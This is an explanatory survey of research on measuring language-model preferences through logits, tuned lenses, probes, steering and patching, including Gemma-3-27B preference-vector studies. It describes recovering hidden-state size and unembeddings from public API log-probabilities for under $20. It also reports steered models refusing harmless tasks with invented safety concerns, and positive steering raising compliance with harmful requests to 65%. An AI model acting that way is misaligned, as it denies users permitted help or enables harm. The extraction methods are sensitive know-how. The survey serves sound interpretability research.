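Suppose the immediate reading gives "A" a probability of 0.30. The researcher then samples 20 chains of thought, of which 16 end with "A" at 0.99 and 4 with "A" at 0.01, for an average of 0.79. Both figures are correct, because the model usually chooses B when it has to answer at once and A when it can think first.

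The second figure also loses most of the precision that makes logits attractive. As with judge models that reason first, each chain ends with nearly all the probability on one answer, so the researcher has to average over many chains, and with 20 the standard error is about 0.09. The size of the margin at the end of a chain is hard to interpret too, because once the reasoning has concluded that A is better, "A" will get a very high logit whether the choice was easy or close.

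Duan and colleagues tried to train a model to give the answer it would reach after reasoning, without doing the reasoning each time. For each of 39,279 questions, the model wrote two chains of reasoning. The team averaged the distributions over the option letters at the end of the two chains, then trained the same model to produce that average immediately, at its first answer token. The training used only the model's own conclusions, without an answer key or a stronger model.

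On nearly 11,000 test questions with known answers, Qwen3.8-27B scored 73.8% without reasoning and 79.5% with it. The retrained version scored 79.2% in a single pass, but the gains varied widely by kind of question. The training recovered most of the benefit of reasoning on recognising a user's intent, classifying emotions and judging harmful requests. It recovered a quarter or less on GPQA and MMLU-Pro, two difficult tests of knowledge and reasoning. Duan and colleagues conclude that a model can learn to weigh the evidence for each option in one pass but can't reproduce a calculation with several steps that way.

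If the same holds for preferences, an immediate reading could come to match the reasoned choice when the model only has to weigh the options, as with a kayak and a sum of money. It would do worse when the model has to work out what each option leads to, such as by calculating the returns of two portfolios over several years. This is an extrapolation, since the tests mostly measured accuracy. Reasoning can correct an error on a factual question, but when it changes a preference, there may have been no error to correct.

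Retraining also changes the model. The retrained model's first-token margin takes little compute to read, but it is a prediction of what the original would choose after reasoning, and checking it requires running the original's reasoning on a sample of the questions. To study the original model, it is better to read the preference under the conditions in which the model will work. That means using the immediate margin for a classifier that answers in one token, and sampling many reasoning chains, preferably with the tool calls that follow them, for an agent that reasons before it calls a tool.

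## How much of the model's internal state can be recovered from its logits?

A logit margin measures the vector that produced it, whether or not it also predicts behaviour. One margin gives very little information about that vector, but the log-probabilities of the whole vocabulary are usually enough, in theory, to determine it completely, because the last step from the vector to the logits is simple.

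### From log-probabilities back to a vector

Write $u$ for the last residual-stream vector after normalisation, and $w_i$ for the unembedding's column for token $i$. The token's logit is the dot product $w_i \cdot u$. Softmax hides the absolute level of the logits but keeps their differences, so for any token $i$ and a fixed reference token 0,

$$\log P(i) - \log P(0) = (w_i - w_0) \cdot u$$

Each token gives one linear equation in the entries of $u$. If $u$ has $d$ entries and $d$ of the difference vectors $w_i - w_0$ are linearly independent, the equations have exactly one solution, so anyone who has the unembedding can calculate $u$ from the log-probabilities.

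Take a toy model with two dimensions and three tokens, A, B and C, whose vectors are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (−1, −1). The state (0.8, 0.3) produces logits of 0.8, 0.3 and −1.1. An observer who sees only log-probabilities can work out that A leads B by 0.5 and leads C by 1.9. Calling the unknown state $(x, y)$, the observer has

$$x - y = 0.5, \qquad 2x + y = 1.9$$

Adding the equations gives $3x = 2.4$, so $x = 0.8$ and $y = 0.3$.

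An observer who sees only the margin between A and B has the first equation, and a whole line of states satisfies it:

| State | Logits of A, B and C | Margin of A over B | Probability of C |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.8, 0.3) | 0.8, 0.3, −1.1 | 0.5 | 0.09 |
| (2.0, 1.5) | 2.0, 1.5, −3.5 | 0.5 | 0.003 |
| (−0.5, −1.0) | −0.5, −1.0, 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.82 |

In the last row, the model would usually write C, which is another case of the off-option mass problem. In the largest GPT-2, the vector has 1,600 dimensions instead of two, so a margin fixes one combination of its entries and leaves 1,599 dimensions free, apart from the constraints from normalisation.

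*All or None* (2024) uses the term "diversity condition" for the requirement on the difference vectors together with a similar requirement on the states. The condition is easy to meet when the vocabulary is much larger than the number of dimensions.

The calculation also works on real models. Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2025), in *Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature*, took log-probabilities from four open models and ran each set backwards through the final layers of every model. Normalisation gives all of a model's final vectors the same length before the learned scale and offset are applied, so the recovered vector should have that length only if the same model produced the log-probabilities. The deviation from that length was several orders of magnitude smaller for the correct model than for any other. The test also distinguished OLMo 2 from its previous training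 checkpoint.

Rounding makes recovery less exact. In *Extracting Model Precision from 20 Logprobs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues infer that OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 compute logits in BF16, a 16-bit number format. Between 16 and 32, BF16 can represent only multiples of 0.125, so logits of 20.27 and 20.30 both become 20.25. Solving for the vector from rounded logits amplifies the rounding errors most in directions where changing the vector barely changes the logits.

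Those directions matter more than their small effect on the logits suggests. Xu (2026), in *The Smallest Singular Directions of the Unembedding Matter Disproportionately for Next-Token Prediction*, took the 5% of directions that the unembedding amplifies least and replaced the vector's component there with an average one. In ten open models, this moved the logits less than random changes of the same length did, but on average it changed the predicted distribution several times as much. A minority of texts drives that average, and the replacement changed the prediction more than random changes did in only 47 to 68% of texts, depending on the model. These directions matter because two plausible next words, such as "cup" and "glass", may differ mainly along directions in which most of the vocabulary hardly differs. A reconstructed vector can therefore be very close to the true one and still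 put the wrong option first, so a researcher who wants only the margin is better off reading it directly.

### Why 1,600 numbers determine 50,257 logits

The vector from which a model computes its logits can be recovered because the logits are redundant. In the largest GPT-2, 1,600 well-chosen logit differences determine this vector, which determines the other 48,656 differences.

Yang, Dai and colleagues (2017), in *Breaking the Softmax Bottleneck*, treated this as a weakness. The log-probabilities of real language can be written as a table with a row for every possible context and a column for every token. A model whose final vector has $d$ entries can only produce tables of rank at most $d+1$, meaning that all the rows are combinations of at most $d+1$ of them. Yang and colleagues argued that natural language needs a much higher rank, because the next word depends on context in so many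 ways. They built a model that removes the limit by averaging several softmax distributions. It lowered the best perplexity on a standard test of text prediction from 51.1 to 47.7 (lower is better).

Later work suggests that the softmax bottleneck may matter little for the most likely tokens. In *The Softmax Bottleneck Does Not Limit the Probabilities of the Most Likely Tokens*, Basri and Jacobs (2026) prove that even a random unembedding can give accurate probabilities to a fairly large number of top tokens. *Lost in Backpropagation* (2026) notes that a model with only two dimensions can put the right token first with almost any probability, and argues that the output layer does its harm during training, by restricting the gradients that pass through it. The bottleneck therefore gives little reason to distrust the margin between two labels in a forced choice.

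The same redundancy lets outsiders find the size of a model's hidden vector without access to its weights. As they collect full sets of logits for more prompts, the number of linearly independent sets stops growing when it reaches that size. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) used this fact to study commercial models through their public interfaces. For under $20, they recovered the complete unembedding of two OpenAI models, ada and babbage, up to a linear transformation, and confirmed that their hidden vectors have 1,024 and 2,048 entries. OpenAI and Google then changed their interfaces to make this harder. Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024), working concurrently, estimated the size for gpt-3.5-turbo at about 4,096 in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*.

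"Up to a linear transformation" means that the outsider gets every vector in an unknown coordinate system, as if someone had rotated and stretched them all in the same way. This is enough to train a linear probe, because the probe's weights can compensate for the transformation. But the outsider can't tell which entry of the real vector a recovered number corresponds to.

Carlini and colleagues also found an exception to the diversity condition. The final vectors of the smallest GPT-2 have 768 dimensions, but its logits vary in only about 757. If the vectors don't vary in the other 11 or so, the logits lose no information. If they do, and the unembedding maps those dimensions to zero, whatever the model stores there never reaches the logits.

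### Do similar logits mean similar internals?

The same algebra also applies to comparing models. *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations* (2020) and later papers prove that if two models give exactly the same next-token probabilities for every prompt, and the diversity condition holds, the final vectors of one are a linear transformation of the other's. Nearly equal probabilities do not guarantee that the vectors are even approximately related in this way, as Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025) prove in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*

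Two models can produce nearly identical probabilities from differently arranged internal states. Suppose each model has four tokens whose vectors lie at the corners of a square centred on the origin, in the order A, B, C, D in the first model and A, C, B, D in the second. Each state points towards the token it favours. If the token vectors have length 10 and the states have length 1, the favoured token gets a logit of 10, its two neighbours get 0 and the opposite token gets −10. The favoured token then has a probability of 0.9999 in both models. But the state favouring A is opposite the state favouring C in the first model and opposite the state favouring B in the second. Linear transformations keep opposite vectors opposite, so none can map each state in the first model to the state that favours the same token in the second.

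The log-probabilities of the rejected tokens do show the difference. When A is the most likely token, C's log-probability is 20 lower than A's in the first model and 10 lower in the second. Measures that weight each token by its probability miss this difference because the rejected tokens have almost no chance of appearing. Nielsen and colleagues define a different distance, based on how log-probabilities vary, and prove that models close by that measure do have similar representations. They also trained image classifiers that performed about equally well but had quite different internal vectors. Two language models that make the same choices in a preference test may therefore be organised quite differently internally.

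### What the full set of logits leaves out

Even with perfect precision and every token in the vocabulary, the calculation returns only the normalised vector at one position in one layer.

Normalisation has already removed the vector's length, so any information that the model keeps there is lost. (The formula contains a tiny constant to prevent division by zero, so a trace of the length remains, but it is negligible in large models.)

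The calculation doesn't recover the earlier layers either, because many different computations could produce the same vector. Those layers can also hold distinctions that are hard to find in the probabilities. Wang, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models*, trained probes to tell English sentences from scrambled versions, and the probes usually worked best on middle layers. For Google's Gemma-2-9B, the English-trained probe separated grammatical from ungrammatical Swedish sentences with an AUROC of 0.83, against 0.66 for the average log-probability of the sentence's tokens. That average uses only the log-probabilities of the tokens in the sentence, so the full logits may still carry the same distinction.

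The vectors at other positions in the prompt affect the logits only through what the attention layers copy into the last position. These layers may copy more than one would expect. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) prove in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* that two different prompts almost never produce the same last-position vector in standard models. They found no such pair in billions of comparisons across six models.

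In principle, the last vector identifies the entire prompt. Someone with the model's weights who worked out the prompt could run the model on it and read every activation in every layer. If the result also holds after normalisation, a full set of exact log-probabilities for one token would be enough for that person to recover the prompt and all the activations.

In practice nobody can do this yet. Nikolaou and colleagues' method needs the vectors at all positions, and they leave recovery from the last one alone to future work. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026), which also uses all positions, says that there is only one correct answer and that the difficulty is in computing it. The proof also assumes exact arithmetic, so rounding can break the guarantee. But the theorem does show that saying a vector "contains" information means little, since the last vector almost certainly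 contains the prompt's punctuation whether or not the punctuation affected the answer.

### What a one-word answer reveals about a picture

*What do your logits know?* (Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues, 2026), a study from Apple, tested how much someone can extract with ordinary tools and only some of the logits. It used three open models that accept images (Qwen3-VL-8B, LLaVA-7B and Llama-3.2-11B). Each model received a picture and a question, such as whether the picture contained a blue sphere, and answered in one word. Some pictures were photographs. The others were 2,400 computer-generated scenes, along with copies of them degraded by noise or blur. Each scene had three to ten cubes, spheres and cylinders in two sizes, two materials and eight colours.

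For the first token of each answer, the researchers recorded the residual stream at every layer and the largest final logits. They also used a tuned lens, a learned translation of each layer into vocabulary scores, to record the answer tokens' provisional logits at each layer, which together form the tokens' "trajectory". They trained probes to predict facts about the picture from each of these three types of data, and tested the probes on other pictures.

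The final logits came from a fixed list of tokens, those that reached the highest values anywhere in the training data. The shortest list had only "Yes" and "No". Longer lists grew in multiples of the number of layers, so one logit per layer means 30 to 40 logits and 15 per layer means roughly 500 to 600. These are the results for Llama-3.2-11B on the computer-generated scenes, with linear probes:

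| What the probe reads | Noise level (error) | Target's shape (accuracy) | Target's colour (accuracy) | Target's size (accuracy) | Number of other objects (error) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (baseline) | 1.00 | 0.33 | 0.12 | 0.50 | 2.00 |
| Residual stream, best layer | 0.01 | 1.00 | 0.78 | 0.83 | 0.73 |
| Trajectory of "Yes" and "No" | 0.07 | 1.00 | 0.66 | 0.73 | 1.32 |
| Final logits of "Yes" and "No" | 0.77 | 0.37 | 0.14 | 0.55 | 1.78 |
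| All spellings of yes and no | 0.21 | 0.53 | 0.29 | 0.63 | 1.65 |
| 1 logit per layer | 0.12 | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.67 | 1.40 |
| 2 logits per layer | 0.07 | 0.98 | 0.75 | 0.72 | 1.18 |
| 5 logits per layer | 0.05 | 1.00 | 0.78 | 0.77 | 1.01 |
| 15 logits per layer | 0.03 | 1.00 | 0.78 | 0.81 | 0.88 |

The two logits that decide the answer reveal very little about the model's internal state. When probes use them to predict noise, the error falls only from 1.00 to 0.77, although Fedzechkina and colleagues describe the accuracy as high. With a few hundred logits, the probes do almost as well as with the residual stream.

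Some of this information comes from the question rather than the picture. Every question names the target's shape, so a probe that recovers the shape may only be recovering the question's wording. Most questions also name one other property, usually in a phrase like "yellow sphere". The researchers therefore tested separately the cases where the question mentioned the target's colour, size or material and the cases where it didn't. The probes predicted mentioned properties better, but they also predicted unmentioned ones above chance from the logits for the spellings of yes and no alone, and with high accuracy from half as many logits as the model has layers.

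The logits contained less information about objects that the question didn't ask about. Using 15 logits per layer reduced the average error in counting these objects from 2.00 to 0.88. The same probes predicted two of four other background properties with accuracies of 0.70 and 0.77. Their accuracies on the other two were only 0.53 and 0.59, where guessing gives 0.50. These two were hard to predict even from the residual stream (0.56 and 0.60).

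The photographs are the clearest case. The question might be about a bicycle, while the probe predicted whether the picture also contained a person. Using the logits of "Yes" and "No", the probe performed at chance for all three models, with an accuracy of 0.50. Using two logits per layer raised its accuracy to between 0.73 and 0.84, and using 10 or 13 per layer raised it to between 0.90 and 0.92. With the residual stream, accuracy was 0.93 or 0.94.

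This is the toy calculation on a larger scale. Each extra token adds a measurement of the same final vector, along its own direction. It doesn't follow from the algebra that a few hundred measurements would be enough for a vector with thousands of entries. Fedzechkina and colleagues suggest two reasons why the unneeded information is still there. Each layer adds to the residual stream instead of replacing it, and the next question put to a general-purpose model can't be predicted.

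They also compared final logits with trajectories containing equally many numbers, and concluded that the two hold similar information. Linear probes do give similar results on both. But on Llama's trajectories, a small neural network detected a person with an accuracy of 0.90, compared with 0.69 for a linear probe. A linear probe on the same number of final logits reached 0.76. The trajectories may therefore hold more information than the linear comparison suggests.

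Users of commercial services see fewer logits, typically the top 20. Fedzechkina and colleagues simulated this by replacing the rest with the lowest visible value. Even with the longest list of tokens, the accuracy for colour fell from 0.78 to 0.36 for Llama, and the accuracy for an unmentioned person from 0.90 to 0.58. Both reduced accuracies are still above chance, and in their trials a probe beat chance with as few as 100 queries.

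### Decodable is not the same as used

Fedzechkina and colleagues point out that probing measures whether information is available, not whether the model uses it. A probe may recover information about a person from the logits even if that information didn't affect the model's answer to a question about a bicycle.

In the toy model, a fact can be recoverable from the logits without affecting the preference between A and B. The margin between A and B is $x - y$, and the logit of C is $-(x+y)$. Suppose the model uses the sum $x + y$ to store whether the prompt mentions a retired teacher. A probe that reads all three logits could detect the mention perfectly, but the sum has no effect on the margin. Raising the sum from 1.1 to 3.5, as in the second row of the earlier table, leaves A ahead of B by exactly 0.5 and changes only how often the model writes C.

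In the image study, the models use information about noise. On about 1,000 photographs that contained the object in question, applying the strongest Gaussian noise to the whole image lowered LLaVA's average probability of "Yes" from 0.84 to 0.03. No probe could have shown this effect, because the evidence comes from changing the picture and observing the answer. By contrast, the probe could detect the unmentioned person from several hundred logits, but not from those of "Yes" and "No" alone, which suggests that the person's presence didn't affect the answer, at least not in a way that a linear probe can detect.

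A model can also use information that can't be recovered from its logits. Even if the model weighed returns against risks to arrive at its margin of 0.4 between the two portfolios, many combinations of returns and risks give 0.4, so the margin isn't enough to work out which figures the model used.

A researcher can identify the part of the last vector that affects the choice without an experiment, because it is the component along $w_A - w_B$. A change perpendicular to that direction doesn't affect the margin, except through the rescaling that normalisation causes. For earlier layers, the researcher has to change the activations and measure the effect on the margin, because later layers can convert a change in another direction into one along $w_A - w_B$.

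Information that can be recovered from the logits may not have influenced the model's preference. Suppose a probe on 600 logits predicts which of two options most people would call kinder. The model's last vector then contains information about kindness, but the model may still have chosen the option because it came first. A better test would be to rewrite the options so that the other one is kinder, keeping the order and the rest of the wording unchanged. If kindness plays a part in the choice, the margin between the two options' logits should change.

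## How is a preference read from activations, and what does that add?

Rewriting the options shows which features of a question affect the choice, but not how the model gets from the question to the answer. With an open-weight model, researchers can record the activations and change them while the model runs. A lens converts an intermediate vector into scores for the vocabulary, and a probe predicts a preference from such a vector. Both show what information the activations contain. To test whether changing that information changes the choice, researchers add a direction to the activations (steering) or replace some of them with activations from another run (patching).

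### Lenses: the margin at every layer

The logit lens from *interpreting GPT* applies the model's last two steps, normalisation and the unembedding, to the vector $h_\ell$ from an earlier layer:

$$\text{LogitLens}(h_\ell) = \text{LN}(h_\ell)\,W_U$$

Applying the logit lens after a layer gives the logits the model would produce if the later layers added nothing. To follow a preference, a researcher runs the forced-choice prompt, applies the lens at the last position after each layer, and subtracts the logit of "B" from the logit of "A" to get the margin for portfolio A. Suppose the margin is −0.2 after layer 20, 0.6 after layer 30 and 0.4 at the end. Layers 21 to 30 then moved the vector towards "A" overall, so the researcher can examine those layers next.

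In GPT-2, the lens usually produces nonsense or crude predictions in the early layers and something close to the final prediction well before the last layer. But the lens can miss information that the model holds. When a text repeats the phrase "when people say plasma", GPT-2 correctly predicts the second "plasma", yet the lens ranks the word first only in the very last layers. The model must have kept some record of the word until then, in a form that the lens doesn't decode.

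The logit lens works only if the earlier layers use roughly the same coordinates as the last one. In the toy model with three tokens, the state (0.8, 0.3) gives A a margin of 0.5 over B. Suppose an earlier layer holds the same state turned by 90 degrees, as (−0.3, 0.8), and a later layer turns it back. Ignoring normalisation, the lens gives A a margin of −1.1 over B at the earlier layer, so the model would appear to prefer B at first and then switch to A.

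Real models have this problem too. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues, 2023) found that for BLOOM and OPT 125M, the lens's top-ranked token in more than half the layers was often the last token the model had read. In GPT-Neo-2.7B, the lens systematically favoured some tokens over others. Averaged over many texts, its distribution differed from the model's final one by 4 to 5 bits at most layers, compared with only 0.0068 bits between the final outputs of a small and a large Pythia model. A lens biased towards "A" would show an early preference for whichever option has that letter, so it needs the same swapped prompts as the logits do.

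Their remedy is the tuned lens, which the Apple study of image questions also used. It first passes the vector through a learned matrix $A_\ell$ and offset $b_\ell$:

$$\text{TunedLens}(h_\ell) = \text{LogitLens}(A_\ell h_\ell + b_\ell)$$

The tuned lens has a separate matrix and offset for each layer. Training adjusts them on ordinary text, without labels, to bring the lens's distribution as close as possible to the model's final distribution. The tuned lens was much less biased than the logit lens and predicted text better at every depth.

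The tuned lens is trained to predict the model's final answer from an earlier layer, such as layer 20, so it may predict an answer that the model hasn't yet computed at that layer. Its learned matrix could rely on a feature that merely tends to accompany the answer. Belrose and colleagues checked for this by finding the directions with the most influence on the lens and removing them from the model's activations. Removing these directions also tended to have an unusually large effect on the model's output. This is good evidence for the method in general, but it doesn't establish that the model used any particular early margin between two portfolios.

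A lens is also limited for studying preferences in particular, because it scores tokens. At the end of "You receive a kayak", it shows which word might come next but little about how much the model values a kayak.

### Probes: predicting a utility from one vector

A probe can look for any property, whether or not a token expresses it. To train one on preferences, the researcher first measures a utility for each of many options from pairwise choices. The model then processes each option alone, and the researcher saves the activation vector $x$ at one layer and one token. A linear regression finds the weights $w$ and constant $b$ that best predict the utilities:

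$$\hat{u} = w \cdot x + b$$

The vector has thousands of entries, so the regression usually penalizes large weights, and the researcher tests it on options not used to fit it.

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika and colleagues gave models single outcomes and trained probes on the models' activations to predict each outcome's Thurstone mean and variance, using the same choices as before. The probes predicted unseen choices better in deeper layers and in larger models. In the largest models, they did almost as well as utilities fitted separately for every outcome.

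The probe experiment adds to the choice data by showing that the activation vector for "You receive a kayak" contains the information needed to rank the kayak, even though the model has nothing to compare it to. Choices alone can't show this, because a model could choose consistently by comparing each pair from scratch. The kayak also isn't listed first or second, so the activations can't include a position bias, although the choices used to train the probe can.

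I think the probes don't establish Mazeika and colleagues' conclusion that value systems exist as internal representations. If a vector captures the meaning of "You receive $500,000" or "An asteroid impacts Earth", a regression can learn from the training choices that money ranks high and disasters rank low, even if nothing in the model represents either as good or bad. The probe's accuracy would still rise with model size, because larger models encode text in more detail and make more consistent choices for the probe to predict.

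### How a probe's accuracy fell from 95% to 65%

The usual safeguards are a test on new data and a comparison with simpler predictors, and both can go wrong in ways that are hard to notice. *Reading Human Preference from Looped Transformer Internal States* (Kirin, 2026) corrects the results of its own first version. It tests whether the activations of Ouro-2.6B-Thinking, a model that passes each token through its layers four times, show which of two replies a person preferred, not which one the model preferred.

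| What predicts the preferred reply | First version | Corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Small nonlinear network given both replies | 95.2% | 64.7% |
| Linear probe on the difference between the replies | 84.5% | 61.5% |
| Linear probe that labels one reply at a time | 21.75% | 54.9% |

Three controls account for the changes.

- **Scoring both orders.** The first version always tested the network with the preferred reply first. Rerun that way, the network scored 94.9%, but with the preferred reply second it scored 19.2%. It had mostly learned to pick the first reply. The correction takes half the difference between a pair's scores in the two orders, which is the same arithmetic that removes position bias from a logit margin.
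- **Splitting by pair.** The linear probe's data included each pair twice, as the difference between the two vectors and as its negative. A random split put one copy in training and the other in the test, where the probe got it right automatically. For the probe that labelled single replies, 74% of the test replies had their partner in the training data, with the same conversation and the opposite label. The probe tended to copy the partner's label, which is how it scored far below chance.
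- **Keeping the end of the text.** The second version cut long conversations off at 384 tokens. The two replies come at the end, so 649 of 8,000 test pairs, nearly all of them because of the cut, became identical and counted as errors. This made the linear probe look four to five points worse than it was.

A weak but real signal remains, since picking the longer reply was right only 51.8% of the time. Kirin also withdrew the first version's main evidence that the model stores preference as a comparison instead of giving each reply its own value. A linear probe can't distinguish the two, because scoring the difference, $w \cdot (h_1 - h_2)$, is the same as scoring each reply and subtracting, $w \cdot h_1 - w \cdot h_2$.

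### The preference vector in Gemma-3-27B

The most thorough study of a model's own preferences in its activations is by Gilg and colleagues, who had Gemma-3-27B and Qwen-3.5-122B choose which of two tasks to carry out. The 6,000 tasks included real user requests, competition maths, harmful requests and prompts that put values in conflict. The researchers trained the probe on 4,000 tasks, set its penalty on 1,000 and tested it on the remaining 1,000, whose utilities came from a separate round of choices. The probe used the activations at the token that closes the user's message. Gilg and colleagues call its weights $w$ the preference vector.

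On Gemma, the predicted and measured utilities of unseen tasks had a correlation of 0.867, so the probe explained about three quarters of the variance. On topics left out of training, the correlation was 0.834. For Qwen, the correlations were 0.943 and 0.872. The same kind of probe was also trained on the output of Qwen3-Embedding-8B, a separate model that turns text into vectors, to find out how much of this the text alone could explain. This second probe predicted both models' utilities less well, and the gap was larger on new topics.

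The preference vector was trained on tasks, but it also separated true statements from false ones, by 1.9 standard deviations on Gemma. This could mean that the model evaluates truth as good, or that the vector combines several things that assistants are trained to favour.

A stronger test than whether the probe predicts choices better than a text encoder is to keep the task fixed and change the model's preference for it. After a prompt such as "you adore cheese", the changes in the probe's scores for cheese-related tasks correlated at about 0.95 with the changes in the model's choices. Another test changed one sentence of a ten-sentence biography from expressing an interest in a subject to expressing a dislike of it. In 36 of 40 comparisons on Gemma, the task on that subject had the largest change in probe score among 50 tasks.

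The best-known result uses an "evil" persona prompt. Gilg and colleagues paired 500 harmful requests with harmless ones on the same topics, wrote a reply fulfilling each request, and applied both probes at the end of each reply.

| Score of the harmful version minus the harmless one | Default assistant | Evil persona |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on Gemma's activations | −4.52 | +1.15 |
| Probe on the text encoder | −3.23 | −1.01 |

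The text encoder received the same conversations, including the persona prompt, but the difference in its scores didn't change sign, so the text alone can't easily explain the sign change in Gemma. But the sign changed only on Gemma and only at the end of the reply. At the end of the user's message, and on Qwen at either place, the evil persona moved the difference towards zero without reversing it. The text encoder's score for true and false statements did change sign when the prompt told the model to lie, so a sign change alone doesn't prove an evaluation.

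### Do different personas share the vector?

Gilg and colleagues then measured the preferences of six personas besides the default assistant, including a mathematician, a slacker and the evil character. If the assistant's probe predicted only what the assistant would like, its correlation with another persona's utilities should be about the same as the correlation between the two personas' utilities. It was higher for every persona. The evil persona's utilities had a correlation of −0.15 with the assistant's, but when the assistant's probe was applied to activations from the evil persona, its predictions had a correlation of +0.243 with that persona's utilities. The probe's correlation was also higher than the correlation between the utilities in all 42 combinations of a training persona and a different test persona.

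A correlation of 0.243 explains about 6% of the variance, so "shared" needs qualification. When Gilg and colleagues trained a probe on one non-default persona and applied it to another, its predictions correlated more with the first persona's utilities (0.67 on average) than with the second's (0.43). Training on four personas instead of one, with the same number of tasks, raised the average correlation on new personas from 0.49 to 0.71. The personas seem to share part of a representation, with additions specific to each.

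How the model acquires the persona may also matter. In Llama-3.1-8B, the probe transferred to eleven characters that the model had learned through fine-tuning. But when Gilg and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen-3.5-122B to adopt a sadistic persona, probes transferred in neither direction (correlations of −0.10 and +0.05). A probe that works on a model's ordinary behaviour could therefore fail after further training.

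### Steering: pushing the choice

To steer, a researcher adds a direction to the activations during the run and lets the later layers continue from the changed vector:

$$h' = h + c\,m\,\hat{w}$$

Here $\hat{w}$ is the probe's weight vector scaled to length 1, $m$ is the average length of the residual-stream vectors at that layer, and $c$ sets the strength. In the main experiment, Gilg and colleagues added the preference vector to the tokens of one task at layer 23 of Gemma and subtracted it from the tokens of the other. The model chose the task with the added vector about 1% of the time at $c = -0.06$ and about 99% of the time at $c = +0.06$. They tested 150 pairs of tasks, each in both orders. Random directions of the same length had no effect.

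A push of 6% of the vector's usual length is small, and the control makes general disruption an unlikely explanation. The exact range is less certain than the effect itself, because the researchers chose 0.06 after looking at the results. Steering only one task produced about half the swing. When both tasks were harmless, a negative push could reliably make the model less likely to choose a task, but a positive push had little effect, perhaps because the model already rated most such tasks highly.

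The vector also changed the model's choices under the personas. On average across six of them, steering both tasks moved the rate at which the model chose the steered task from about 5% to 95%.

Gilg and colleagues argue from several observations that the vector tracks preference rather than compliance with the persona prompt. The two are hard to separate because the evil character is told to like harmful tasks, so a direction for "this is what the prompt asks for" would also change sign under that persona. The most persuasive evidence comes from steering. With a positive push, the model chose whichever task received it, including the harmless one that the evil persona's prompt told it to despise. If the vector increased compliance, the push should always have moved the model towards the harmful task. Moving the persona prompt to an earlier message barely weakened the effect. A probe trained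 without any persona prompt also correctly predicted choices when a prompt gave reasons both for and against a task, such as a maths problem about cheese for someone who loves maths and hates cheese.

Gilg and colleagues acknowledge that this doesn't exclude every explanation based on instructions or on how prominent a task is in the context. A direction that represents "this is the one to do" might produce the same steering results, though it would explain less well why the vector predicts the utility of a task that the model processes alone. Some results also fit poorly with the preference account. When they applied the vector to open-ended requests, strong negative steering made the model refuse harmless tasks by inventing safety concerns, and strong positive steering made it turn down work as beneath it. Liking tasks more should not make the model turn them down. Positive steering also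 raised compliance with harmful requests from 0% to 65%, so the vector affects refusals as well as choices between tasks.

### When removing the vector changes nothing

Steering shows that a direction can change a choice. To test whether the choice depends on that direction, a researcher subtracts the direction's component, $(h \cdot \hat{w})\,\hat{w}$, from every vector. When Gilg and colleagues did this, Gemma made the same choice in 98 to 99% of pairs, even when they removed the direction at layer 23, where steering worked best. So the preference vector is enough to control the choice but isn't necessary for it.

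They suggest, plausibly, that the choice depends on many directions, so the others can make up for the loss of one. But removing random directions changed more choices, between 4% and 25%, which is odd because a random direction normally accounts for only a tiny share of a vector with 5,376 entries. I wouldn't put much weight on the comparison until someone explains this.

The probe predicted utilities better on Qwen than on Gemma, but steering had almost no effect on Qwen. At a strength of 0.05, the swing was 0.06, compared with 0.94 on Gemma, and steering up to 40 times as strongly barely helped. The test used only ten pairs, and Qwen sends each token through a changing subset of its components, which may make steering harder. Still, this is the clearest case here of a probe with excellent accuracy and no demonstrated influence on the choice.

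### Patching: moving a choice between runs

Steering can push the activations into states that no real prompt would produce. Patching partly avoids this problem by using activations from another run. The researcher saves a vector while running a donor prompt, then runs a recipient prompt with the saved vector substituted at the same place. If the answer changes to match the donor's, the vector carried information that the later computation uses.

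Gilg and colleagues took two prompts that presented the same two tasks in opposite orders, and copied the vector at the token that closes the user's message from one prompt into the other. Replacing the vector at every layer changed the choice in 56.9% of 9,611 cases. Replacing it at a single layer had almost no effect up to layer 24, changed more than half of the choices at layers 28 to 34, and had no effect at layer 35. Steering on the task tokens worked mainly at layers 17 to 26. This order of layers is consistent with the model evaluating the tasks first and then gathering the result at the end of the message, where later layers use it to write the answer.

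In a follow-up, the ordinary swap changed 84% of choices. It still changed 75% when the tasks were renamed from A and B to 1 and 2, so the vector doesn't just contain a letter. With two unrelated tasks in the recipient, the figure fell to 31%. Gilg and colleagues infer that the vector records both the chosen position and the chosen task, and that these two cues agree when the task is present. I don't see how the cues could agree in a swapped pair. If the donor chose the task in second place, that task comes first in the recipient, so the cues point to different answers. The 31% is good evidence that the vector records position, but explaining the rest of the effect needs another experiment.

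### The logit margin as the outcome

Bianco and Shiller changed the activations of Gemma-2-9B-it and measured the effect on the logit margin, which can shift even when the printed answer stays the same. In their points game, the model received as many points as the number it chose. Some prompts attached pain to choosing 3 and others attached pleasure to choosing 2, with the intensity given as a number or in words. The model always chose 3 when the prompt mentioned neither, but almost always switched to 2 when 3 came with pain, however mild. It also switched for pleasure rated from 1 to 10, but not for pleasure described in words.

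Bianco and Shiller's probes perfectly separated pain prompts from pleasure prompts from the first two layers on. This result means very little, because the wording allows for only 18 prompts of each kind, and a linear classifier with thousands of inputs can separate 36 points under almost any labelling. They tested the probes on the same prompts they had used for training, so they don't claim that the probes generalise.

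They also trained a baseline on word counts alone, which reached an AUROC of 0.741. They acknowledge that words explain part of the probes' success, but the baseline probably understates how much, because every prompt contains either "pain" or "pleasure", and counting those words should separate the two kinds of prompt perfectly.

The interventions are more informative. Bianco and Shiller subtracted the average activation for pain from the average for pleasure and added the resulting direction to the activation at the last token after layer 15. Before the intervention, the average margin of "2" over "3" was 1.25.

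| Direction added | Margin at strength −200 | Margin at strength +200 |
|---|---|---|
| Pleasure minus pain | −0.31 | 2.19 |
| Unembedding of "2" minus unembedding of "3" | −57.9 | 51.1 |

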